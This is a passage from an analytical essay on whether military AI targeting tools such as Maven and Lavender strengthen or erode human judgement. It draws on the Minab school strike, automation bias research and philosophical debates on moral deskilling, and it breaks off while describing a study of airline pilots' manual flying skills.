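# Should Military AI Strengthen Human Judgement or Replace It?

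## What do AI systems do in military decisions, and what is left to people?

Armed forces have used computers to help find targets and plan operations for decades. Since about 2017 they have added machine learning, software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then pick out a missile launcher in a satellite image or estimate whether a person belongs to an armed group. American, Israeli and Ukrainian forces now use such software in decisions to kill people, and commanders formally still make those decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, stated the official position in a March 2026 post: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026, *Beyond Targeting*).

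That leaves open what counts as a final decision. The term covers both a commander who studies a target for an hour, argues with an analyst and asks for a newer photograph, and one who clicks through forty recommendations in a morning. The dispute is over whether the software should replace commanders' judgement, assist it without changing their skill, or make them better at judging.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and human-machine teams

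A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or analyses information for a person who decides, and it may recommend an action. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts decision-support systems by function. Some describe, by collecting data and displaying it on a map; some predict, by estimating what an enemy unit will do next; and some prescribe, by recommending a course of action. One product can do all three.

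The difference between support and autonomy matters for regulation because the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that generates target recommendations, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Yet if the person approves whatever appears on the screen, a support system behaves like an autonomous weapon with a short delay. Nadibaidze and colleagues are therefore wary of the word "support", which implies that the software helps the person's judgement when it may displace that judgement.

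Human-machine teaming, broadly defined, is any arrangement in which people and machines share a task and each does part of the perceiving, analysing or deciding. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, use the term more narrowly, for a process with a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. An artillery piece does not meet this definition, because it does what its crew expects and adds no information of its own. A drone that classifies targets by itself does, because its operator must take the classifications into account and the operator's next order changes what the drone does. The usual argument for teaming is that people do better where context matters, and machines do better where the work needs volume, speed or endless repetition.

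### From sensor to target list

Soldiers call the steps of a strike the kill chain. Someone detects an object, identifies it, nominates it as a target, checks whether attacking it is lawful, approves the attack and afterwards assesses the result. The American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, went through all of these steps. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and most public information about the strike comes from officials who spoke anonymously, many of them to the Los Angeles Times (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

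The software at the centre of the chain was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which fuses more than 150 data inputs into one picture of the battlefield. Such software does the most work in detection. After a satellite passes over an area, computer vision algorithms search the image for launchers, towed guns, radars or ships, and the whole staff can see the results in Maven in real time, according to a practitioners' account, *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. Analysts then review what the algorithms have highlighted, and they have reason to. In tests before the Iran war, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps, and it did worse in terrain unlike the deserts that dominated its training data. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the head of the agency that ran the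 program, maintained in 2024 that its models matched or beat people at detection. The models may have improved, or the tests may have differed, and neither the test results nor his claim is a safe guide to what Maven could do by 2026.

The site in Minab did not need to be detected, because an American intelligence database had listed it for years as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The mistake came at the next step, identification, which means settling what a thing is and who uses it. The building stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so this correct judgement never reached the people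 who drew up the target list.

Nomination turns identified objects into proposed targets. Software can rank them, match them with available weapons and offer a commander options. People decide what the operation is for, and therefore what is worth hitting. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to prepare a list and weigh each entry against the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Staff entered the Minab site into the system along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, rightly cautions that nothing in the public record establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. People had given the system a wrong label, which it quickly passed on.

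### The legal check

Under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, an attacker has duties that apply to every target on such a list. Distinction requires directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. States codified these duties in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the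 core duties as customary law.

Software can mark no-strike zones, estimate how many people are in a building, model the blast of different bombs and suggest a smaller one. People still have to make evaluative judgements, which the facts alone do not settle. Nobody can measure whether a given number of deaths is "excessive", because there is no common unit for comparing a radar station with the family in the house next to it. The size of the military advantage depends on the commander's plan, and what is "feasible" depends on how much delay the commander will accept. An engineer could write a limit into the software, such as a maximum number of expected civilian deaths for each class of target, but someone would still have chosen that number before seeing the case.

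Anyone who knew that the building in Minab was a working school would have known not to bomb it, so proportionality was not hard to judge. The failure was in judging how much verification is enough when a government wants more than 1,000 targets hit in a day. Teams that specialise in preventing civilian harm had come to review such sites routinely, though no rule required it. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, planners did not involve it, and none of its members looked at the site. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error. United Nations investigators concluded in September 2026 that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

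### Approval, and how far to trust the machine

Approval is the step formally left to people, and there are two accounts of what went wrong when US commanders approved a strike that hit an Iranian school. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies. CNN's sources, as summarised by Straight Arrow News in *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, said that the targeting systems had warned that some records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway because they were in a hurry.

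If the first account is right, the staff showed automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice, or its lack of an alert, when the available evidence shows it to be wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide it into errors of commission, where people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because no alert came. Treating the absence of a flag as clearance is an error of omission. In CNN's version the alert came and people set it aside, so excessive trust in the software had little to do with it. Both versions could be true of different people in the same chain, but they call for different remedies, because users who keep checking can catch what the software misses but can't stop a commander who will not wait.

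People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when it is as good as or better than the alternative, which is called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on its own wrong judgement instead.

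Calibrated trust lies between the two errors and means relying on a system as much as its actual accuracy warrants. This is difficult because people pay less attention to a system with a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Calibrated trust can also mean not intervening at all. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the Navy instructs the pilot not to touch the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual correction makes a crash more likely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) uses this example to argue that placing a person in front of a machine guarantees nothing and sometimes makes things worse. The argument is sound for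 a launch, which has a physical optimum that engineers can test thousands of times, but it applies less easily to deciding how many deaths would be justified by destroying a radar station.

The last step is assessing a strike's effects. Maven can store damage reports, but people have to go back and investigate who died and why. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, considers this the most important step. He told O'Connor (2026), for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that without such checks nobody can say whether AI tools are making things better or worse. After Minab, the Pentagon and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell military buildings from civilian ones. The Yeshiva World reported in *TARGETING OVERHAUL* that Maven still cannot correct the official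 databases. The software now does more of the checking, which may help catch the next school before it is struck but may also give analysts another reason to stop checking themselves.

### Maven, Gospel, Lavender and Delta

Maven began in 2017 as a project to sift drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. It became a targeting system in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 cell in Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Army leaders hoped to have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each one to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split those decisions equally, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

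In the Iran war, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a think-tank estimate that the American campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, according to a commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review what they were about to hit. Such speed limits how much judgement anyone can exercise, whether or not it also weakens restraint.

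Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings to attack in Gaza. According to the Israeli magazine +972, another system, Lavender, used surveillance data on Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants to score people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A tracking program, Where's Daddy, showed when people on the target list had entered their homes. The Israeli military says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023.

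How analysts used Lavender's output is disputed. According to +972's sources, as described by Nadibaidze and colleagues, intelligence staff checked a sample of the names for two weeks, found the list about 90 percent accurate and stopped checking. The sources said analysts then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. At 90 percent accuracy, a list of 1,000 names contains about 100 people who do not belong on it. The Israeli military answered that both systems are merely tools for cross-referencing intelligence and that human analysts always identify the targets. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept.

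The claim about the 20 seconds is best treated as a serious allegation, since one side relies on anonymous insiders and the other largely on an institution defending itself. The Israeli reply does not fully answer it, because an analyst can formally identify a target in 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues prefer a reading that would place the problem higher up the chain of command. If senior officers decided in advance how many mistakes they would tolerate, even an analyst with excellent judgement and plenty of time would still have applied their threshold.

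Ukraine's Delta is closer to the descriptive end. The defence ministry built it with NATO partners to combine reports from many sources on a live map, which commanders use with other intelligence to decide where and how to attack. Even a map may influence those decisions. Peter Layton, in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, suggests that such systems favour what can be counted, such as destroyed vehicles, over things like an enemy's will to fight, and that this may have helped push Ukraine towards static, attritional warfare in 2023. He calls the idea conceivable but unprovable, and minefields are a simpler explanation for the static fighting. His more useful point is that designers choose how much weight the machine and the person each have in a team.

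### Three aims for a designer

Designers of military AI can aim to replace, support or strengthen human judgement. In replacement, the machine's judgement is meant to stand, with a person supervising or absent. The catapult launch is an example, and few people would want that judgement returned to a person. In support, the software searches and sorts while the person goes on judging, and the person can still judge as well as before when the software is off. Strengthening aims at upskilling, which means raising a person's own ability to judge, as shown by performance both with and without the machine. The opposite is deskilling, in which a person loses an ability, or never acquires it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it.

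Suppose that analysts classify 80 of 100 test sites correctly on their own and 92 with the software. A year later, they still score 92 with the software, but without it they might score 68, 80 or 88. An armed force that tests them only with the software cannot tell whether their own skill has declined, stayed the same or improved.

| Aim | Accuracy of the pair | Accuracy of the person alone afterwards | Quality of reasoning |
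|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the judgement | At least as high as that of the best person; the machine alone may do as well | May fall; matters as a backup when the system fails | Matters mainly in those who build the system and set its limits |
| Support it and leave skill intact | Higher than the person alone | No lower than among colleagues who worked without the system | No worse than before |
| Strengthen it | Higher than the person alone | Higher than among colleagues who worked without the system | Better, including on new cases and when the advice is wrong |

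The comparison with colleagues matters because people improve with practice anyway, so an analyst who hasn't improved in a year may have fallen behind. To see how people weigh advice, an examiner needs to record their judgement before they receive it. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, military cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise their answer.

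Reasoning is the hardest of the three to score. A site either is a school or is not, so a test of identification has an answer key, but a test of proportionality has none because two conscientious officers may disagree about the same strike. Raters can still check whether an officer noticed the wall and the soccer pitch, asked how old the photograph was, considered a smaller weapon, and could name a fact that would have changed the decision. Moral deskilling, the loss of the ability to notice what matters morally and act well on it, would show up in these answers even if accuracy scores stayed high.

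## Why might relying on machines weaken moral judgement?

The argument that machines could cause moral deskilling in armed forces comes mainly from Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, wrote mostly about armed drones and robots, but she also discussed software that recommends targets. Researchers at West Point, the US Army's academy, had built an algorithm that ranked members of a terrorist network by their value as targets, and it tended to place mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. Vallor asked what would become of officers who relied on such rankings to decide whom to attack, and on similar software to decide whether to kill or capture them. Her argument has four premises:

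1. Judging when to use force, against whom and how much is a skill. A person can have good intentions and still be bad at it.
2. People acquire this skill by exercising it repeatedly, with good models to copy and correction from others who already have it.
3. When machines select targets and recommend how to strike them, soldiers and officers make fewer of these judgements themselves.
4. Whoever supervises the machine needs the same skill in order to know when to overrule it.

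If all four are true, the people who are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes will gradually lose the ability to do so, or never gain it.

### How the argument works

The idea that moral judgement resembles a skill goes back to Aristotle. On this view, an honest person knows not only that lying is wrong but also whom to tell a hard truth, when, and how much of it. She learned this by telling the truth many times, at first with guidance from someone better at it. Virtue requires this skill and the will to use it reliably and for the right reasons, so an officer with excellent judgement who ignored it whenever it was inconvenient would not be virtuous. Because virtue depends on the skill, a profession that loses the skill also loses the virtue.

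In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) extended the argument to new media and social robots. Hovd's critique of that paper, *Tools of war and virtue* (2023), lists what she thinks moral skill depends on: models to learn from, basic motivation, adequate mental and emotional resources, and surroundings that offer enough practice. Software mainly threatens to reduce practice, but it is also a poor model. A lieutenant can learn by watching a good major hesitate over a target and hearing why, but she can't learn much that way from a system that reaches its answers almost instantly and by a process unlike her own.

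Vallor accepts that soldiers in a firefight make snap judgements under terrible conditions, with little time for moral reflection. But she thinks those judgements draw on skill they built up earlier, which is why some soldiers see at once that they should not shoot. Without such people somewhere in the chain of command, good rules of engagement won't prevent a disaster, because nobody will know how to apply them.

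The premise about supervisors matters most for decision-support systems, which leave approval to a person. Vallor's example is software that defends a government network and asks a human for permission to counterattack. The supervisor has to decide whether the system has identified the right attacker and whether the response is proportionate. If the software has prepared all such responses for years, the supervisor may have had little chance to learn how to make those judgements.

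Any weakening of moral judgement would probably appear late. The first officers to supervise a new system will have trained without it, and they may supervise it very well. Their successors will have always worked with it. An army that evaluated the system during its first five years could therefore correctly find no loss of judgement among the officers it tested, even if their successors' judgement later proved weaker.

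Vallor also thinks that losing moral skill would matter even if robots one day made fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers, though she grants that fewer civilian deaths would have to count in the robots' favour. She compares moral skill to craftsmanship. We would regret a world in which nobody could make a beautiful chair, even if factories made excellent ones, and she thinks the loss of moral skill would be far worse. She adds that soldiers' own restraint separates them from mercenaries and criminals, and lets enemies and civilians live with them after the war.

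The comparison with crafts is the weakest part of her case, because few people would accept more civilian deaths to keep officers in practice. The point about supervisors is stronger, because it should worry even someone who cares only about outcomes. As long as people are supposed to catch machines' mistakes, they need to be able to do so. Whether a machine could become good enough to need no supervisor belongs to the case for replacing human judgement.

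### Practical wisdom

The skill in question is *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, define it as the ability to recognise and weigh the morally important features of a situation and then deliberate well about what to do. Aristotle distinguished it from *techne*, the skill of producing something according to known rules. Calculating a bomb's blast radius is a matter of techne, while deciding whether to drop it on a particular building at a particular time takes practical wisdom.

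Hovd retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, that shows the difference between what the law permits and what is right. In 2004 Scharre's sniper team was hiding near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan when a girl of about five or six came along the trail with some goats. She was spotting for Taliban fighters, which by Scharre's reading of the law made her a lawful target. Nobody on the team considered shooting her, and nobody raised the possibility when they later discussed what had gone wrong with the mission. The soldiers knew without an argument that it would be wrong.

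Practical wisdom matters in more than one school of ethics. Someone who thinks that only consequences matter still has to notice which consequences are at stake, and someone who follows rules has to interpret them and recognise exceptions. Rebera and Wood therefore think that military educators should teach practical wisdom regardless of which ethical theory they prefer.

*Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026), by two instructors at the US Army Command and General Staff School, applies Aristotle's claim that we become just by doing just acts to commanders who use AI. Ringquist and Thompson point out that habits form whether or not anyone intends them to, so an officer who repeatedly defers to a recommendation is training herself to defer. This can happen even while her decisions improve, because the software may well be less biased than she is. They also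 think that an officer who routinely ignores a useful tool lacks prudence, and they want staffs to learn to plan both with and without AI.

They describe the temptation to take the quick answer as *akrasia*, Aristotle's term for weakness of will. The term fits an officer who knows she ought to look at the photograph again but approves the strike because she is tired. It doesn't fit an officer who never thinks of the photograph, which is the case Vallor's argument predicts. She is not acting against her better judgement, so urging her to be more disciplined would not help much.

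*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) similarly warns leaders not to treat AI as a substitute for conscience, or legal compliance as a substitute for judgement. The chapter borrows the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of a moral remainder, the burden that stays with someone who has done harm for good reasons. A commander who rightly orders a strike that kills a child has still killed a child, and should recognise that. None of this is evidence that commanders who use AI are losing practical wisdom. Ringquist and Thompson discuss Israeli targeting in Gaza at length but expressly decline to judge whether the leaders involved had lost any moral skill.

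### Two hundred approvals

Suppose that an officer reviews 200 targets nominated by a machine, approves them all, and rejects none. What can anyone conclude from this?

A careful officer with an excellent list and a careless one with a poor list could both approve all 200 nominations, so the number of approvals reveals less about an officer's judgement than it might seem. If one nomination in ten were wrong, the rate that +972's sources gave for Lavender, about 20 of the 200 would be mistakes. Assuming that errors are independent, the chance of a list with no mistakes would be less than one in a billion, so the officer would almost certainly have approved some bad targets. But if only one nomination in 200 were wrong, a list of that length would contain no mistakes about 37 percent of the time, and approving everything could be right.

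The skills the officer has practised depend on what she did before each click. At 20 seconds per target, she finishes the list in a little over an hour. For each one, she has time to read the label, look at the picture, check that the fields are complete and confirm that the recommended weapon is available. She gets faster at these checks, which is a real skill, but she is also practising agreement. She hasn't had to form a view before seeing the recommendation, think of another way to achieve the same purpose, or tell an impatient colonel that the strike should wait for a newer photograph.

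The feedback she gets may also do little to correct her judgement. She soon learns that the missile hit the building, that the building collapsed and that the cell finished its list on time, and her superior may congratulate her on finishing on time. News of who was inside arrives months later, if at all, and probably goes to an investigator or a lawyer rather than to her. When she hears nothing, it is easy to assume that she was right to approve the strike. And since she has rejected no targets, she can't look back at one and ask whether she was too cautious.

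So she has not learned what a bad nomination looks like, because she has never found one. She doesn't know whether the system makes more mistakes with schools than with warehouses, or with old records than with new ones. She also hasn't worked out how many civilian deaths she would accept for a given military gain, since the software gave her each number with a recommendation and she never had to defend a number of her own. If the 201st target is a clinic with an out-of-date label, she will have only what she knew before she started to help her judge it.

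A major with 15 years of targeting experience may know a great deal, because she has compared many such cases, argued about some and later found out that she got a few wrong. A lieutenant in her first posting has mainly the 200 approvals to learn from.

### Drone pilots and mercy

Some critics defend the old martial virtues, such as courage, loyalty, honour and mercy, against the claim that remote warfare makes them obsolete. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that drone pilots thousands of kilometres away need no physical courage, and that they can hardly show mercy, because compassion is a response to a particular person and a screen may not show enough of that person. Rebera and Wood answer with a case from Ukraine. In 2023 Ukrainian drones chased Ruslan Anitin, a Russian draftee, up and down his trench until he came out, raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected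 a trick but held off. Officers of the 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred briefly and ordered his capture, and a drone guided him to Ukrainian lines. One pilot later said he had felt sorry for Anitin, even though he was an enemy.

The case disproves the strong claim that a screen makes mercy impossible. It doesn't show how common such mercy is, and Ukrainian pilots often work close to the front, in danger themselves. It also barely affects Vallor's argument about automation, because no software had scored the man or recommended a strike. The pilots saw him through the drone, and they and their officers decided what to do about him, using the judgement that Vallor wants soldiers to exercise.

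Nigel Biggar, a theologian at Oxford, replies to Vallor directly in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He expects drone operators to become better judges, because pain, fear and anger are less likely to mislead them and because they gain experience in making decisions. He says they will be "differently skilled, not de-skilled". This is a good reply about remote pilots, who do make decisions, but an officer approving a long list may have stopped doing so.

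Rebera and Wood add that remote soldiers have more time and less stress than infantry, so we can reasonably hold their decisions to a higher standard. That is true of a crew watching one house for a week, but not of a targeting cell that aims to make 1,000 decisions an hour. They also see a danger of automation bias, and think soldiers will need to assess machine-made proportionality estimates and resist trusting an algorithm over a comrade, especially a subordinate. The analyst who noticed the changes at the Minab school was the kind of person they have in mind.

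### Character or institution?

The most serious objection comes from Hovd, who argues that Vallor's case depends on military virtue being a separate kind of virtue that soldiers can learn only in war. Vallor does write in her later paper that soldiers cannot acquire it in a classroom or even a simulator. Hovd thinks this can't be right, because most soldiers see too little combat to form any habits there. He adds that if only combat could teach a person to judge the use of force, Congress would be as unfit to oversee the army as Vallor's inexperienced supervisor is to oversee a robot.

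Hovd's example is Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot whom Vallor herself admires. On 16 March 1968 American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Thompson realised what was happening and landed his aircraft between the advancing troops and a group of fleeing civilians. He had grown up in a family that valued discipline and integrity and denounced racism in Georgia, and he had been a Boy Scout and active in the Episcopal church. Hovd suggests that this background prepared him at least as much as the war did, and that such a person could supervise autonomous weapons responsibly.

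This refutes the claim that only war teaches moral judgement in war, but not the weaker claim that such judgement also takes practice. Being conscientious before medical school helps a student become a good surgeon, but she still needs patients to practise on. In a 2013 paper, Vallor requires only that supervisors have made decisions of "the very same or a similar kind". Thompson could also see the bodies and the soldiers. Good character shows a person what to do once she grasps what is happening, but an officer looking at a building number and a recommended bomb may never grasp it. Hovd acknowledges that people of good character still need awareness of a new situation and may need new practical skills.

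Hovd then explains the harm differently. He argues that military virtue depends on the institution in which people exercise it, much as a basketball player's skill depends on the rules. When the NBA widened the lane under the basket, dominant tall players became less effective though they had not changed. New weapons can weaken an army's moral competence in the same way, and Hovd's example is the American drone campaign. Drones made air strikes cheaper and reduced the staff and political risk involved, so the United States carried out more of them. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, defended the strikes on the grounds that the technology was not unlawful in itself and that the United States had targeted enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd objects that Koh ignored the scale of the strikes, including the effect on people of living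 for years under armed aircraft, which no operator was in a position to assess.

The officer with the 200 targets has the same difficulty. Each strike might pass a proportionality test while the strikes together empty a district, and nobody is responsible for assessing their combined harm. More practice at judging single targets would not solve this. Hovd concludes that moral deskilling is most likely to be found among military leaders rather than average operators. Much of the Minab case fits his account better than Vallor's, since the analyst's log did not reach the targeting database and Central Command had cut the team that might have checked.

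The remaining disagreement is over who has to hold the knowledge. Hovd sees little problem with ethical know-how moving from professionals to technology and institutional structures, provided the institution keeps it. A list of protected sites, for example, is often more reliable than an officer's memory. But lists go out of date, and someone in the institution has to notice when they do. On Hovd's account, an army would therefore still need skilled judges, though fewer of them, and some would be higher in the hierarchy.

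### Is "deskilling" the right word?

Guha and Galliott (2023), in *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, agree that Vallor's question is important but dispute how she frames it. They doubt that deskilling is the right concept, think that conflating "the warrior" and "the soldier" obscures the issue, and consider the picture of autonomous weapons behind the worry highly speculative.

The history of the word "deskilling" gives some support to the first doubt. Harry Braverman, a Marxist writer on labour, used it in 1974 for what factory owners did to craftsmen. Management broke the work into small tasks and took the knowledge for itself, and workers lost control over their own labour. A commander with Maven, however, gains power over more targets than any predecessor had. If deskilling means losing power to one's employer, it describes her badly, though it describes her staff somewhat better.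 Vallor had set this economic meaning aside and used the word for the loss of the skill itself. Even so, the objection means we cannot assume that what happened to machinists will also happen to officers.

The words "warrior" and "soldier" carry different ideals. A warrior, in the usual sense, has a personal code of honour and proves himself by facing danger, while a soldier belongs to an organisation and acts under orders and law. Someone who mourns the warrior may be mourning courage under fire, which a targeting officer at a desk never needed much of. The officer still has a soldier's duty to judge proportionality.

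Vallor's thought experiment about robots with flawless moral judgement was fairly criticised as speculative. That criticism is much weaker when applied to decision-support systems, which already exist, although their effect on the people who use them is still uncertain.

Gökhan Güneysu, a Turkish legal scholar, defends Vallor in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026). He replies to Biggar that a person whose new skills are of a lower level has lost skill, whatever we call it, and to Guha and Galliott that other occupations provide good evidence of deskilling, which we should expect to see in armies too. He also draws on the social psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken people's restraints on violence. In authorisation, someone in authority appears to have made the choice already. Routinisation turns the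 killing into a series of small procedural steps, and dehumanisation strips the victims of their individual identity. A ranked list of numbered targets could encourage all three.

Güneysu goes too far, though, when he finds early signs of moral deskilling in Israeli soldiers' conduct in Gaza, including their ridicule of the dead. Nobody measured those soldiers' judgement before and after they used the software, and many who misbehaved may never have used it. He himself mentions other causes, such as permissive rules of engagement, and concedes that further research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanisation is due to AI.

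### Conditions for upskilling

Vallor does not want armies to give up these technologies, and she considers a complete reversal unrealistic. She thinks computers have raised workers' skills, for example by freeing clerks from filing and copying, about as often as they have lowered them. In the 2013 paper she proposes that armed forces automate only where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate and leads to intolerable errors. Shooting down incoming rockets is a plausible case, since people are too slow to do it. Everywhere else, soldiers should keep many opportunities to exercise moral judgement, and their superiors should continue to expect it of them.

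Within those limits, she sees two ways AI could improve people's judgement. It could supply more information about the morally important features of a battlefield, and give soldiers feedback on how well their habits and patterns of decision-making match the standards of their profession. For the officer with 200 targets, the software might show that a wall now separates a building from the base next door. At the end of the month, it might show that she had asked for a smaller weapon twice in 90 strikes on houses. The officer would still make the decisions in both cases.

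The second idea carries a risk, because someone has to turn professional standards into something a computer can score, and officers may then learn to satisfy the score instead of the standards. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* offers a useful test: AI helps when it increases the amount and quality of morally demanding practice and reflection, and harms when it replaces them with signals of compliance. A box marked "proportionality considered" is one such signal. Experiments are needed to find out whether an interface can prompt officers to actually reflect on proportionality.

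Vallor's further condition is that commanders, educators and designers all recognise that soldiers need a way to develop moral skill. In her later paper she doubted that market and cultural forces were pushing in that direction, and the headline goals for Maven do not suggest that they are now. An armed force that saves time with software can use it to think longer about each target, to handle more targets or to reduce staff, and the Army promoted Maven for the last two.

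### Which premises need evidence?

Vallor calls it "an empirical question" whether a given technology deskills its users, and most of her argument depends on facts that nobody has yet established for soldiers. Practice with feedback almost certainly builds ordinary skills, but it is less clear that wisdom grows in the same way. Swartwood, a philosopher who defends the comparison between wisdom and expertise, acknowledges that research on wisdom gives few specifics about how to develop it, and that other philosophers see important differences between wisdom and expert skill. One clear difference in targeting is the feedback. A chess player soon finds out that a move was bad, whereas an officer who wrongly accepted ten civilian deaths for a small gain may never learn that she was wrong, with or without a machine.

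Only some automated systems will take away officers' practice in making judgements, and armies could check which ones do by counting how many cases an officer judges for herself each month, before and after the software arrives. Whether losing that practice weakens her moral judgement is harder to establish. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description* treats whether automating moral decisions diminishes moral skill as an open question, and proposes to study it with philosophy, social psychology and computer science. The closest evidence so far comes from measured skill loss in other work.

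The premise about supervisors is partly conceptual, and it is stronger for some judgements than for others. People can often check an answer that they could not have produced. An officer who would never have found the soccer pitch in a satellite image can see it once someone points to it. Proportionality judgements can't be checked this way. To check whether 12 expected deaths are excessive, she has to weigh them against the military advantage herself, which takes the same skill as making the original judgement. If Vallor is right about practice, a lack of it should do the most harm in judgements like this one.

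## Do people lose skills when machines do the work?

Engineers often automate industrial plants because they regard the operators as slow and unreliable, but they keep the operators on to watch the computer and take over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that people are badly placed to do this job, and that better automation makes it harder. She was writing about control rooms, 30 years before Vallor wrote about officers.

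### Bainbridge's control room

Operators lose their sense of timing when they don't use it. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process smoothly to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After several years of only watching screens, an experienced operator may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people find it easier to recall what they use often. By the time the operator has to take over, something has already gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual. He may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the plant or from his own clumsy correction.

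Watching is also hard. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers made operators write readings in a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A person who hasn't been following events also lacks the background for a quick decision. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called in by an alarm has no time for that.

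New operators may never learn the task in the first place. People come to understand a process by controlling it and seeing the results, and Bainbridge thought that classroom teaching without such practice would mostly be forgotten. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Vallor's argument implies that armies would also lose skills only after a delay.

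These causes would look different in a test. Skills lost through disuse should fade over months or years and return with practice. Inattention can set in within days and disappear once the person looks properly again, so someone may perform worse without having lost any ability. A person who never learned the task will get little from a refresher course. Few studies both test people without the machine and compare the results with a baseline.

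Bainbridge described a further difficulty that practice alone would not remove. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check its decisions step by step as it makes them. The operator can only assess whether the result looks acceptable, relying on the judgement that the company had considered inadequate. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She also suspected that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

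### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Airline pilots are in much the same position as Bainbridge's operators. An autopilot moves the controls, a flight management computer follows the route the pilots entered before departure, and another system checks for faults. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how this had affected the skills of 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from American airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with flight management computers. Each flew a simulator at a NASA research centre in two sessions on one day, while the researchers switched the aids on and off.

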